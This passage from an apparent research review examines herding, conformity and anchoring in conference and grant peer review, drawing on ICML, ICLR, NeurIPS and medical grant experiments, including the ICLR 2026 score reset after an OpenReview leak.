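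Stelmakh and colleagues also raise the possibility that reviewers follow the change in the opener's opinion rather than the opener's initial position. A critic who begins by writing "the rebuttal answers my main concern, and I am raising my score" may help a paper more than an enthusiast who begins by admitting a doubt. In that case, papers opened by critics would be accepted more often. They were in this study, but the team does not claim to have found the effect because the difference was not significant. Still, their data rule it out much less firmly than ordinary herding, because the interval extends to 8 points in that direction, or about 18 after the correction for compliance.

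Speaking later may also carry an advantage. In the group where the critic opened, the team asked the paper's strongest supporter to contribute afterwards, and the supporter may have benefited from answering the criticism. Such an advantage would partly cancel any advantage of speaking first. The trial measures only the net effect of swapping the two reviewers, so a result near zero does not prove that neither position matters.

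The biggest difference from the laboratory studies is that every reviewer could already read all the reviews. Weisband's first advocates had influence when nobody else had yet proposed a decision, whereas the opener at ICML posted after every reviewer had proposed one through a score. Much of the influence between reviewers may occur before anyone posts a message. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that many score changes at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 came within an hour of the reviews' release.

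Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that their result may also differ from earlier ones because reviewing a paper takes more analysis than the toy problems used in laboratories, and people who are reasoning carefully may rely less on the mental shortcuts behind herding. If so, reviewers should be more prone to herding on claims that analysis cannot settle, such as whether a method for supervising today's models would work on far more capable ones. The team did not report results by subject, so it is unknown whether reviewers of alignment papers are more prone to herding than others.

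### Whether conferences need countermeasures

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues concluded from the trial that "no specific measures to counteract herding are needed". They wrote this in *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, a summary for the Peer Review Congress, a meeting about research on scientific publishing. Their blog post, *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, gives the same advice. The journal article is more careful, concluding only that the lack of a common policy on who opens discussions does not make decisions more arbitrary. It leaves open why reviewers come to agree.

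The careful version is better supported. A conference has little reason to have area chairs choose which reviewer opens the discussion, or to worry much if an enthusiast or a critic posts first. The 4-point difference, if real, would slightly favour letting the critic begin, but the evidence is too weak to base a rule on.

The broader conclusion doesn't follow, because reviewers can herd without following the first speaker. Suppose three reviewers give a paper a 3 and the fourth, who has found something valuable in it, gives it a 6. The fourth sees that she is outnumbered and drops to 4 without hearing any new argument. She has herded, and would have done so no matter who spoke first. If this happened to every such paper in the trial, the two groups would still have had the same acceptance rate. Reviewers might also follow the most confident reviewer or the area chair. The spread of scores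 fell equally in both groups, which is compatible with any of these explanations and also with reviewers persuading each other by good arguments.

The trial also took place at a conference where reviewers first scored papers independently, which is a strong safeguard. Its result is therefore not reassuring about panels that skip this step, as the two-hour reviewing call proposed in the 2021 exchange about an alignment journal would. The first person to give a verdict on such a call would be in much the same position as the first advocates in the laboratory groups.

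## How reviewers change their scores after seeing those of others

Reviewers in a conference discussion can see each other's scores before anyone posts a message. In the ICML 2020 trial, the scores for a paper moved closer together no matter who opened the discussion, so seeing the scores may itself have influenced reviewers. Researchers tested for this influence in a 2017 medical grant competition by showing reviewers made-up scores that contained no information about the proposals and counting how many changed their minds.

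### Invented scores in a grant competition

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Each proposal received about nine reviews. Reviewers worked online, did not know who the applicants or the other reviewers were, and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

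The website then showed most reviewers a range of scores, such as "2–5", next to their own. The team had invented the range but attributed it to other reviewers. Reviewers who had given a score from 3 to 6 were randomly shown a higher or lower range. Those who had given a 1 or 2 always saw higher scores, and those who had given a 7 or 8 always saw lower ones. A control group saw only their own scores again. Everyone could then revise their scores. The organisers based the awards on the initial scores, so no one could lose a grant because of the experiment.

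Reviewers changed their score in 47% of the 393 reviews in which they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. With so few control reviews, the true rate in that group could be as high as about 10%, but a second look alone clearly doesn't explain the 47%. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point.

It can be rational for reviewers to move their scores toward those of others. If four reviewers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate of a proposal's merit is the average of all four scores. A reviewer who gave a 7 and learns that the other three averaged 4 should move to 4.75. By that standard, the medical reviewers moved too little, as people usually do when they receive advice. But an area chair could calculate the same average from the initial scores without any reviewer revising theirs.

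The team also varied whether it attributed the other scores to researchers in a similar area of medicine or to data scientists. Reviewers were about equally likely to change their score whether the other scores were attributed to their own discipline or another.

The reviewers' own characteristics made more difference. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, after adjusting for career stage, confidence and other factors. The gap was widest when few of a proposal's reviewers were women, and disappeared when about 60% were. The team measured status by h-index. The top tenth of reviewers had an h-index above 68, meaning more than 68 papers with more than 68 citations each, and changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the others.

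Reviewers who keep their original scores have more influence on a panel's final average. The experiments on group estimates showed that this improves the average if those people are also the most accurate. Teplitskiy and colleagues could not measure accuracy directly, but they did check how far each reviewer's initial score was from the other reviewers' average for the same proposal. This distance was about the same for men and women and almost unrelated to h-index. So there is no sign that the reviewers who kept their scores were better judges, although closeness to the consensus is a poor test of someone who sees what others miss.

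### Why the pattern could penalise unusual work

Reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. Suppose a conventional proposal gets four 5s, and an unusual one gets two 8s and two 2s. Both average 5. If the reviewers of the unusual proposal then see each other's scores and change their own by one point at these rates, each 8 falls by 0.64 on average and each 2 rises by 0.24, so the proposal's average drops to 4.8 while the conventional one's stays at 5.

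A 0.2 drop in score can be enough to lose a grant. When Teplitskiy and colleagues recalculated the ranking from the revised scores, only two of six winners kept their places, even though the scores that prompted the revisions were fictitious. Applicants who understand this have a reason to propose work that no reviewer will hate. An alignment paper could face the same problem if reviewers disagree about whether the risk it addresses is urgent or imaginary.

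However, the 64% and 24% do not come from a randomised comparison, because reviewers with extreme scores could only see scores on one side of their own. Reviewers who gave a 2 may have found a fatal flaw, which a colleague's higher score would not fix, while those who gave an 8 may have had only a general enthusiasm. Among middling scores, where chance decided whether the other scores were higher or lower, reviewers raised and lowered their scores about equally often. After the team adjusted for other factors, reviewers were still reluctant to raise very low scores, but very high scores were no more likely to change than middling ones.

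### What reviewers write when they change a score

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this trial with a second one, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals for research on the human microbiome. The stakes were higher, with five awards of up to $50,000. Reviewers gave scores from 1 to 9, and most then saw an invented range of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, regardless of their own score. Some ranges therefore included the reviewer's own score, which provided a neutral comparison. The form also asked reviewers why they had or hadn't changed their score.

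Across both trials, reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by an average of 0.76 points relative to those who saw neutral scores, while reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. But reviewers who gave high scores were more likely to see lower ones, so this comparison mixes the effect of seeing lower scores with the effect of having started high. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could have seen either, the drop was 0.63 and the rise 0.56, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in these figures. The gap was wider (0.91 against 0.51) when the team compared reviews by the same person, but those estimates are much less precise. The evidence that criticism has more influence than praise is therefore fairly good for extreme scores but weak for ordinary ones.

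Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists associate criticism with expertise, and that reviewers worry about looking lenient. Reviewers also have a better reason to give low scores extra weight. A single flaw can justify rejecting a proposal, so a reviewer who sees a low score may reasonably suspect she has overlooked one.

The written explanations support the idea that reviewers looked for flaws. Of those who gave an explanation, 85% discussed the proposal itself, for instance its methods or novelty, after seeing lower scores, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after neutral ones. One reviewer had given a 5 and dropped to 3 after seeing a range of 1–3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria, and that the clinical impact would be minimal. Another had given a 2 and kept it after seeing 4–6, writing, "My score is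 not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

The first reviewer's objection may well be correct. But the reviewer looked for it because of an invented number, and might have looked for strengths instead if the number had been higher. Some reviewers may also have changed the score first and found the reason afterwards. A specific technical justification, like the one ICML requires at the end of a discussion, therefore doesn't prove that the evidence changed a reviewer's mind.

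These trials isolate the effect of scores better than any study of a machine learning conference has, but they leave out most of what happens at such a conference. The medical reviewers saw no arguments from colleagues and no reply from the applicants, and in the first trial the invented scores were nearly always on one side of the reviewer's own. The trials also cannot show whether revising scores made them better in general. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, surveyed 52 published experiments on working peer-review systems and concluded that they do not measure the true quality of the work.

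### Score changes at ACL and ICLR

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,870 reviews from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Usually three reviewers judged each paper independently, after which they could read the authors' reply and each other's reviews. They kept 87% of their scores, raised 245 and lowered 248. Most changes were by one point on a six-point scale.

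The team then trained a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep her score. A reviewer's final score depended mostly on her initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Adding information about the authors' reply improved the predictions only slightly, which Gao and colleagues discuss as a sign of conformity. But they measured replies by features such as length, politeness and specificity. A short reply that points to the right table can settle an objection, and these features would barely reflect that. The effect of replies may look small partly because they are hard to measure.

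*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an estimate that reviewers changed scores on 27% of papers at that conference, but that these changes probably altered the outcome for only 6.6%.

At ICLR, changes are more common and almost always upward. In 2024 and 2025, its reviewers scored papers 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, with the acceptance threshold between 5 and 6. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers raised 17% of scores in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and lowered about 1% in each year. The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9–10%. It shrank by more than 40% for papers that ICLR chose for oral presentations and by 6–7% for rejected ones. However, *Paper Copilot* (2025) shows that consensus at ICLR 2025 dropped sharply when the discussion began.

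In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) used the same records to find which scores change. They left out withdrawn papers and compared each initial score with the average of the paper's other initial scores. These are the results for 2025.

| Initial score compared with the others' average | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
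| About 2 below | 43% | 0.5% |
| About 1 below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 above | 22% | 1.6% |
| About 2 above | 10% | 2.7% |
| At least 2.5 above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Reviewers who start far below their colleagues are the most likely to raise their scores, as one would expect if colleagues' scores influence them. But reviewers also raised 35% of the scores that were already level with the others. Colleagues' initial scores can't explain those increases, so many of the increases must have another cause, most likely the authors' reply.

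Very low scores at ICLR are the most likely to rise, and very high scores rarely fall, whereas in the medical trials very low scores were the hardest to shift. About 30% of the ICLR papers had a single low review, at least two points below all the others. ICLR accepted 35% of these in 2025, compared with 29% of papers that had the same average but no such outlier. The reverse case, a paper with one supporter and several sceptics, may be more typical of unfashionable work, but these figures don't show how it fares.

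### Why the records cannot separate persuasion from conformity

Suppose a paper on detecting deception in language models gets scores of 3, 6, 6 and 6. The low scorer objects that the authors never tested their detector on a new model. They run the test, the detector works, and she raises her score to 6. But if the test hadn't convinced her, she might still have raised her score to 6 because she was outnumbered and wanted to end the argument. Both changes would look the same in the public record, and both fit the pattern in the table.

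To separate the effect of the authors' reply from that of other reviews, researchers would need a comparison group of reviewers who read the reply without seeing their colleagues' reviews. ICLR has no such group, so Kargaran and colleagues say they cannot attribute the convergence to the influence of other reviewers. In the medical trials, chance determined what reviewers with middling scores saw. At a conference, a reviewer's colleagues give a paper high scores partly because of its merits, and those same merits may eventually persuade her too.

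Some convergence would probably occur even if reviewers never saw each other's scores. A reviewer who gives a paper a 1 is more likely than most to have misread something, and if she corrects the mistake, her score will move towards the others'. Also, 1 is the lowest possible score, so any change to it must be an increase.

Many ICLR scores changed within an hour of the reviews' release, which left little time for an author reply to have caused the change. Those reviewers were probably responding to their colleagues, but the timing doesn't show whether scores or arguments swayed them, because they could read both. Similarly, *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found that reviewers revised 2.8% of the 3,089 reviews that received no author reply.

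According to Arbuzov and colleagues, Louis and colleagues found that reviewers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 raised 27% of scores when the authors had replied to the review, and 2.7% when they had not. This suggests that just seeing higher scores seldom leads a reviewer to raise her own. But the tenfold difference probably exaggerates the effect of the reply itself, because authors are more likely to reply when they think they have a chance, and a reply also brings the reviewer back to the page that shows her colleagues' scores.

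Reviewers may also adjust a score to match a decision they expect. In 2025, ICLR accepted 53% of papers with a single low score when the reviewer raised that score, and 19% when the reviewer didn't. The higher score may have helped the paper, or the reviewer may have raised it because the area chair already seemed likely to accept the paper. In a set of reviews with half-point scores, *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 66% of half-point changes were at boundaries where they could move a paper into a different recommendation category. Reviewers may be choosing these scores with the decision in mind, but a good rebuttal is also most likely to matter for a borderline paper.

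Arbuzov and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement could arise without new information. They simulated a conference in which each score changed at random, at the rate seen in real reviews with the same initial score and a similar distance from the paper's other scores. In the 2025 data, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 before the discussion to 0.33 after it. In the simulation it rose to 0.26, about three-fifths of the actual increase.

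The simulation shows that a large increase in agreement is not evidence that reviewers learned anything, since a process that ignores the content of the papers produces much of the same increase. It does not show that three-fifths of the agreement is conformity, because its rates came from real reviewers, some of whom had good reasons to change their scores. (Whether the agreed scores are more accurate is a separate question.) Anyone estimating how independent a panel is should therefore use initial scores. Some public data sets contain only the scores from after the rebuttal, which make reviewers look more consistent than they were when they judged alone.

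### The score reset at ICLR 2026

The OpenReview leak of November 2025 interrupted this process for all of ICLR. The conference confirms on its site that it reset the scores and says it also restored the text of the reviews. It learned of the flaw behind the leak on the morning of 27 November and had restored the reviews by the following evening. The leaked file covered 45% of the conference's papers, and one person posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 of them. Outsiders had offered bribes to some reviewers.

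ICLR could not undo only the changes made after the file appeared, because it had reports that people might have known of the flaw since 11 November. Any change during the discussion could have resulted from a threat or a bribe. But the reset also erased changes by reviewers who had found a mistake in their own review or received a convincing answer. The new area chairs had to recover this information from the written comments. ICLR gave them until 6 January and put them in groups of three to consult each other on difficult papers.

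The chairs effectively had each paper's initial scores and a partial record of the arguments, but not the revised scores. This is interesting because a chair who reads that "the new experiment answers my concern" can judge the experiment without also seeing that three reviewers have converged on a 6. However, ICLR treated every paper the same way, so there was no comparison group to test the effect of withholding the revised scores.

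Little analysis of the reset's effects has been published. ICLR took the familiar overall pattern of acceptances as a sign that the approach had worked. Arbuzov and colleagues used the restored scores as a record of reviewers' initial opinions, but did not examine how the reset affected decisions. Neither estimated how many papers would have had a different outcome if the discussion had continued to its planned end. Comparing how well initial scores predicted acceptance in 2026 and in earlier years would be a useful check. In 2025, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher initial average score than a randomly chosen rejected one 87% of the time (counting ties as half), and a higher final average 94% of the time.

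The same leak did much less damage at ACL Rolling Review, the system that collects reviews for several language-technology conferences. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that reviewers had already finalised nearly all their reviews, so the leak could have influenced only a few late ones.

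## Whether agreement reached in discussion is more accurate

Reviewers usually agree more about a paper after discussing it. If they agree because they have found its real strengths and flaws, their verdict should also be more accurate. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because they would need to know the correct verdict. But they can ask a second group to review and discuss the same paper separately. If discussion makes verdicts more accurate, it should increase agreement between the groups as well as within each one.

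A test of held-out agreement measures how often a judgement matches that of qualified people who took no part in forming it. It needs no answer key, so it suits alignment papers whose claims nobody can yet check.

### How the test works

Suppose differences in merit account for a quarter of the variance in reviewers' scores, and reviewers' individual errors account for the rest. The correlation between any two reviewers' scores is then 0.25, whether or not they sit on the same panel. If discussion removes half of the error variance, the correlation rises to 0.4 both within and between panels. If discussion instead makes half of the error variance common to the whole panel, the correlation within panels rises to 0.625, while the correlation between panels stays at 0.25. Someone who saw only one panel would think the second discussion had worked better, although it made no reviewer more accurate.

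Agreement between two panels doesn't show that they are accurate, because both may make the same mistake. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, so that their decisions would be consistent but not correct. Cortes and Lawrence add that if some errors are inevitable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because consistent errors would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

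The test can also undervalue a good discussion. Suppose both panels miss an error in a proof when they first read the paper, and one panel then finds it during discussion. That panel's verdict is now more accurate, but the two panels agree less.

### Doctors and grant reviewers

Hofer and colleagues ran this test in 2000 on reviews of medical care. Thirteen doctors examined the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious harm linked to abnormal laboratory results. They rated how good the medical care had been and how far it had caused the harm. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the records again.

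The table shows their results and those of a later study of grant panels. The two studies used different measures of agreement, but on both measures 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none.

| What the reviewers judged | Within groups, before | Within groups, after | Between groups, before | Between groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the harm | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
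| Quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Grant applications | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

After discussion, the two doctors in a pair agreed with each other much more, but their agreement with doctors in other pairs hardly changed. Stelmakh and colleagues take this as a hint that the pairs agreed for some reason other than finding the right answer, and name herding as a possible cause. Each pair may also have developed its own standard for poor care. Doctors agreed more with their partner than with others even before discussing a record, which suggests that partners had learned each other's standards.

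Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which judged the same 65 funding applications for health research in Finland. Discussion did not make the evaluations more reliable. This summary comes from *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* by Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), who ran a more detailed study in the United States. They contrast their design with earlier work on single or isolated panels, including a 2007 study of award committees by Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio.

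Pier and colleagues formed four mock panels from 42 experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real applications. Three members of a panel reviewed each application in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel discussed only the half with the best average initial scores, and the three reviewers then announced their final scores aloud.

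After discussion, members of the same panel agreed much more with each other, but different panels agreed less. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = .051). Three panels gave one application averages of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 before discussion, and 4.7, 3.0 and 2.0 after it.

The way panels chose applications for discussion probably exaggerates this result. Each panel discussed only applications to which it had given a good initial average, so the initial averages in the comparison were bound to be fairly close together. The final scores were not filtered this way. The study is therefore weak evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels. The filter could also have hidden a modest improvement, but a large one should still have been visible.

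The team's video recordings suggest one way panels diverge. In one meeting, three reviewers had each announced a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very favourable score for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer changed to a 5, a worse score, and the other two immediately did the same. Another panel started with the same average for this application, 3.0, and finished on 3.0. The first panel's concerns may have been justified, but the chair's remark was about which number should express them. Two panels can agree about the science and still give different scores because they interpret a 4 differently.

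In other settings, meetings barely change the overall score. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals to a European Union research programme. Three reviewers scored each proposal alone and then met to agree on a score. The agreed scores were very close to the average of the individual ones, even when the reviewers had disagreed. This similarity doesn't show whether either score was accurate.

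### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has applied the test to machine learning papers. In 2014, its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review about 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew about the other copy. The authors knew about both copies, and the organisers asked them to answer each set of reviews independently.

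| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

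Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The overall disagreement rate is lower because two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by chance. The 2021 figure also includes, as agreements, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*).

The most useful evidence about discussion comes from the 2021 scores. The correlation between the two committees' mean scores was 0.575 when the initial reviews came out and 0.586 after the authors' replies and weeks of discussion, so the committees ended up almost no closer together.

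If the committees' errors are independent, the correlation equals the variance in merit divided by the total variance of the mean scores. On that assumption, the correlation's rise from 0.575 to 0.586 means that error variance fell by about 4% relative to the variance in merit. If it had fallen by half, the correlation would have risen to 0.73. Huang puts the 95% confidence interval for the final correlation at 0.54 to 0.63, so the experiment rules out an improvement that large but not a small one.

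The way authors replied to reviews may have hidden some of the benefit. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. A committee that received a full answer to its objections might then have reached a different decision from one that received none. But only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so this probably had little effect on the overall disagreement rate.

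The 2021 result is consistent with reviewers mostly moving towards their own panel's average, which leaves that average unchanged. A panel can also become less accurate if its average moves for reasons unrelated to merit. Arbuzov and colleagues found this in their simulation of ICLR, in which scores changed at realistic rates without any new information about the papers. They defined the best papers as the top 32% by the quality that reviewers' scores have in common. In the 2025 simulation, these papers made up 61.3% of the selected list before the score changes and 57.7% after, even though reviewers agreed more. Real reviewers learn things from rebuttals and colleagues, so the actual list may have improved.

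Huang describes the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of this kind. NeurIPS has grown a great deal since the second one. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. Newer estimates come from models fitted to ICLR's public scores. Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of decided papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that fresh reviewers would have selected 56% of the same papers in 2023 but 47% in 2027, largely because ICLR 2027 had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

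These estimates differ partly because Huang used final scores and Arbuzov and colleagues used initial ones. Fitting a model to final scores can make agreement reached in discussion look like evidence of a paper's quality. Assuming four reviewers per paper, Huang's model predicted 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 experiment, below the actual 26.6%. But adding random variation in area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%, so convergence among reviewers is only one possible explanation for the gap.

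### Why disagreement between committees does not measure herding

The NeurIPS disagreement rates reflect every source of arbitrariness in the process. Two committees can reach different decisions because they have different reviewers, because one area chair is more lenient, or because one panel followed its most forceful member. The rates alone don't measure how much each contributes.

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some comments described a serious problem that only one committee had found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Committees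 could disagree in all these ways without herding.

Peer review can be very inconsistent even without discussion. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variance in 2014 scores, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They then simulated committees of three independent reviewers with no discussion, and a second committee accepted just over 60% of the papers the first one chose. The real figure was about 50%, but so few papers were accepted that the simulated figure was still within the plausible range, near the top. The larger 2021 experiment leaves less room for chance, but discussion, area chairs and unequal replies from authors could all explain the remaining gap.

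Herding could also raise or lower the disagreement rate. The two committees will disagree more if each follows one of its own members, because they are then effectively two individuals, and less if both follow the same famous researcher's public praise. A conference could therefore have a low disagreement rate because herding is common.

In 2021, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 of the 882 papers, which shows that reviewers' final verdicts were not independent. If each committee had four independent reviewers, the usual number by Huang's estimate, opposed unanimous verdicts would be most likely when each reviewer was equally likely to favour acceptance or rejection. Even then, they would occur for only 1 paper in 128, or about 7 of the 882. With three reviewers per committee, the maximum would be about 28, but only if reviewers were equally likely to accept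 or reject every paper, which they plainly were not. So reviewers had moved towards their own colleagues' views, possibly because one of them had pointed out a real flaw.

### Rejecting weak papers and ranking good ones

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the 2014 scores predicted citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. However, accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, so a weaker correlation is expected even if reviewers judge both groups equally well. Citations measure attention as well as merit. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

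Reviewers' stated confidence predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

Boudreau similarly concludes from published field experiments across science that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The NeurIPS experiment strongly supports the claim about ranking. In 2021, the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for oral presentations or spotlights, which rank above ordinary poster presentations, and only 3 papers were on both lists. The experiment supports the claim about filtering less strongly. One committee accepted 15% of the papers that the other rejected, compared with the 23% it would have accepted by choosing at random.

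Boudreau also finds that interventions often change what reviewers or authors do but have little effect on central judgements. The ICML trial fits this pattern, because changing who opened the discussion had no detectable effect on scores or decisions. The medical grant trials fit it less well, because reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own in almost half of cases. Boudreau allows for such exceptions, noting that evaluations do respond to who the reviewers are and which information the process emphasises. Boudreau's synthesis excludes studies published only in conference proceedings, where much of the research on machine learning venues appears.

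Boudreau expects qualified reviewers to disagree most about work at the edge of current knowledge, because each understands a different part of it. A split panel on a new kind of alignment paper may therefore reflect real differences in expertise. An area chair who presses the reviewers to agree risks losing that information, and the studies of separate groups give little reason to expect the agreed verdict to be much more accurate.

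## Whether reviewers cling to their own first score

Collecting initial scores keeps reviewers' first judgements independent, but it may also make reviewers reluctant to change them. A reviewer who has put a 2 in writing may be less likely to give in to colleagues who merely outnumber her, which is useful, but she may also keep the 2 after authors show that she was wrong.

Suppose she gave the 2 because she thought the authors had tested their lie detector on the same data they trained it on. In their rebuttal, the authors point to the page that describes a separate test set. She raises her score to 3, although she would have given the paper a 5 if she had noticed that page the first time. She is anchoring on her own first score. Authors often complain that reviewers do this. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* quotes a program chair of a 2013 language-technology conference who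 called the rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors".

### How often scores change after a rebuttal

| Conference | What changed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | Scores in a review | 10% of reviews |
| ACL 2018 | Overall score | 13% of reviews |
| CHI 2020 | A paper's mean score | 59% of papers with a rebuttal |
| ICML 2020 | Text of a review | 43% of reviews |
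| ICLR 2024 | Overall score | 19% of reviews |
| ICLR 2025 | Overall score | 25% of reviews |
| EMNLP 2025 | Overall score | 30% of reviews |

The NeurIPS figure comes from *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017). Reviewers changed 1,193 of 12,154 reviews, and the average change was less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

The two highest figures in the table measure something other than changed scores in individual reviews. The figure for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, counts papers whose mean score moved, which can happen when a single reviewer changes a score. Most of these movements were small. According to CHI 2020's *The effect of rebuttals*, 183 of 2,275 papers with a rebuttal moved by half a point or more, and six rose by at least a full point. The ICML figure, from *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity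 of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), counts reviewers who edited their text, whether or not they changed the score.

Reviewers seem to change their scores more often now than in 2016 or 2018, but the conferences differ in ways that affect the comparison. EMNLP, another language-technology conference, allows half-point scores, and *From peer review nuances to best practices* reports that the score changed by more than half a point in only 5.5% of its reviews. The trend within ICLR is better evidence. Among papers that reached a decision, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers changed 19% of scores in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. ICLR has no comparable figure for 2026 because it reset the scores after the leak.

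Some of these changes have little to do with the rebuttal. In *Rebutting Rebuttals*, Dershowitz and Verma (2023) found that ACL reviewers changed 8% of their reviews for papers whose authors sent no reply. They estimated that about 1% of submissions were accepted because of an effective rebuttal. That estimate is probably too low, because they counted a rebuttal as effective only if at least one reviewer ended up further from the panel's original mean. A rebuttal that only persuaded a lone critic to join her colleagues would not count.

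### Other reasons for an unchanged score

Low rates of score change do not show that reviewers are anchored to their first scores. If a reviewer gives a paper a 3 because its idea is old, and the authors reply with a clearer description of the same idea, she should keep the score at 3.

Many reviewers also never engage with the authors' reply. In the 2025 ICLR data of Kargaran and colleagues, reviewers had written back to the authors in 87% of the reviews whose scores they raised, but in only 39% of those whose scores they kept. Workload and guidance probably matter here. At ICML 2020, volunteers from the regular pool updated the text of 34% of their reviews after the rebuttal, compared with 47% for invited reviewers and 61% for a group of newcomers mentored by the organisers. The newcomers had about three papers each, compared with about five for the others, and the organisers had chosen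 them for their reviewing ability, so the comparison can't separate the effects of workload, mentoring and selection.

ICML now requires reviewers to read and acknowledge the authors' response, but they can acknowledge it without addressing its points. *Position* (2026), which proposes a credit system for reviewers, describes a split panel in which both negative reviewers did this. When a colleague asked what still concerned them, they named missing experiments, but the deadline for the authors' reply had already passed. They may have been anchored to their first scores, or they may not have thought about the rebuttal until someone asked.

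The rules can also make it easier to leave a score alone. NeurIPS asks reviewers whose evaluation has changed to revise the review and explain why, which takes more time than leaving it as it is. After the 2016 conference, Shah and colleagues recommended requiring every reviewer to either change or confirm each score at the end of the discussion. They listed how to free reviewers from their initial opinion as an open problem.

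A reviewer's first score may not match her first opinion. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, removed the scores from ICLR reviews and had a language model guess them from the text. Reviewers later raised 31.9% of the scores that were lower than the model's guess and 8.3% of those that were higher. Some reviewers may keep their score a point lower until they have seen the authors' reply, in which case the increase was likely from the start.

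### A trial with a frozen figure

To detect anchoring, researchers need to know what score a reviewer would have given if she had seen the correct information from the start. They cannot observe this for a reviewer who has already seen the wrong information, but they can compare her group's scores with those of a second group that saw the correct information from the start. Ryan Liu and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, which they describe as the first randomised trial on the question.

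The team recruited 108 researchers from nine US universities, nearly all PhD students, who had each published in a computing field within the past five years. Each joined a half-hour video call and reviewed the same short paper, which the team had invented. The team told them the study was about how animations and other new media affect reviews.

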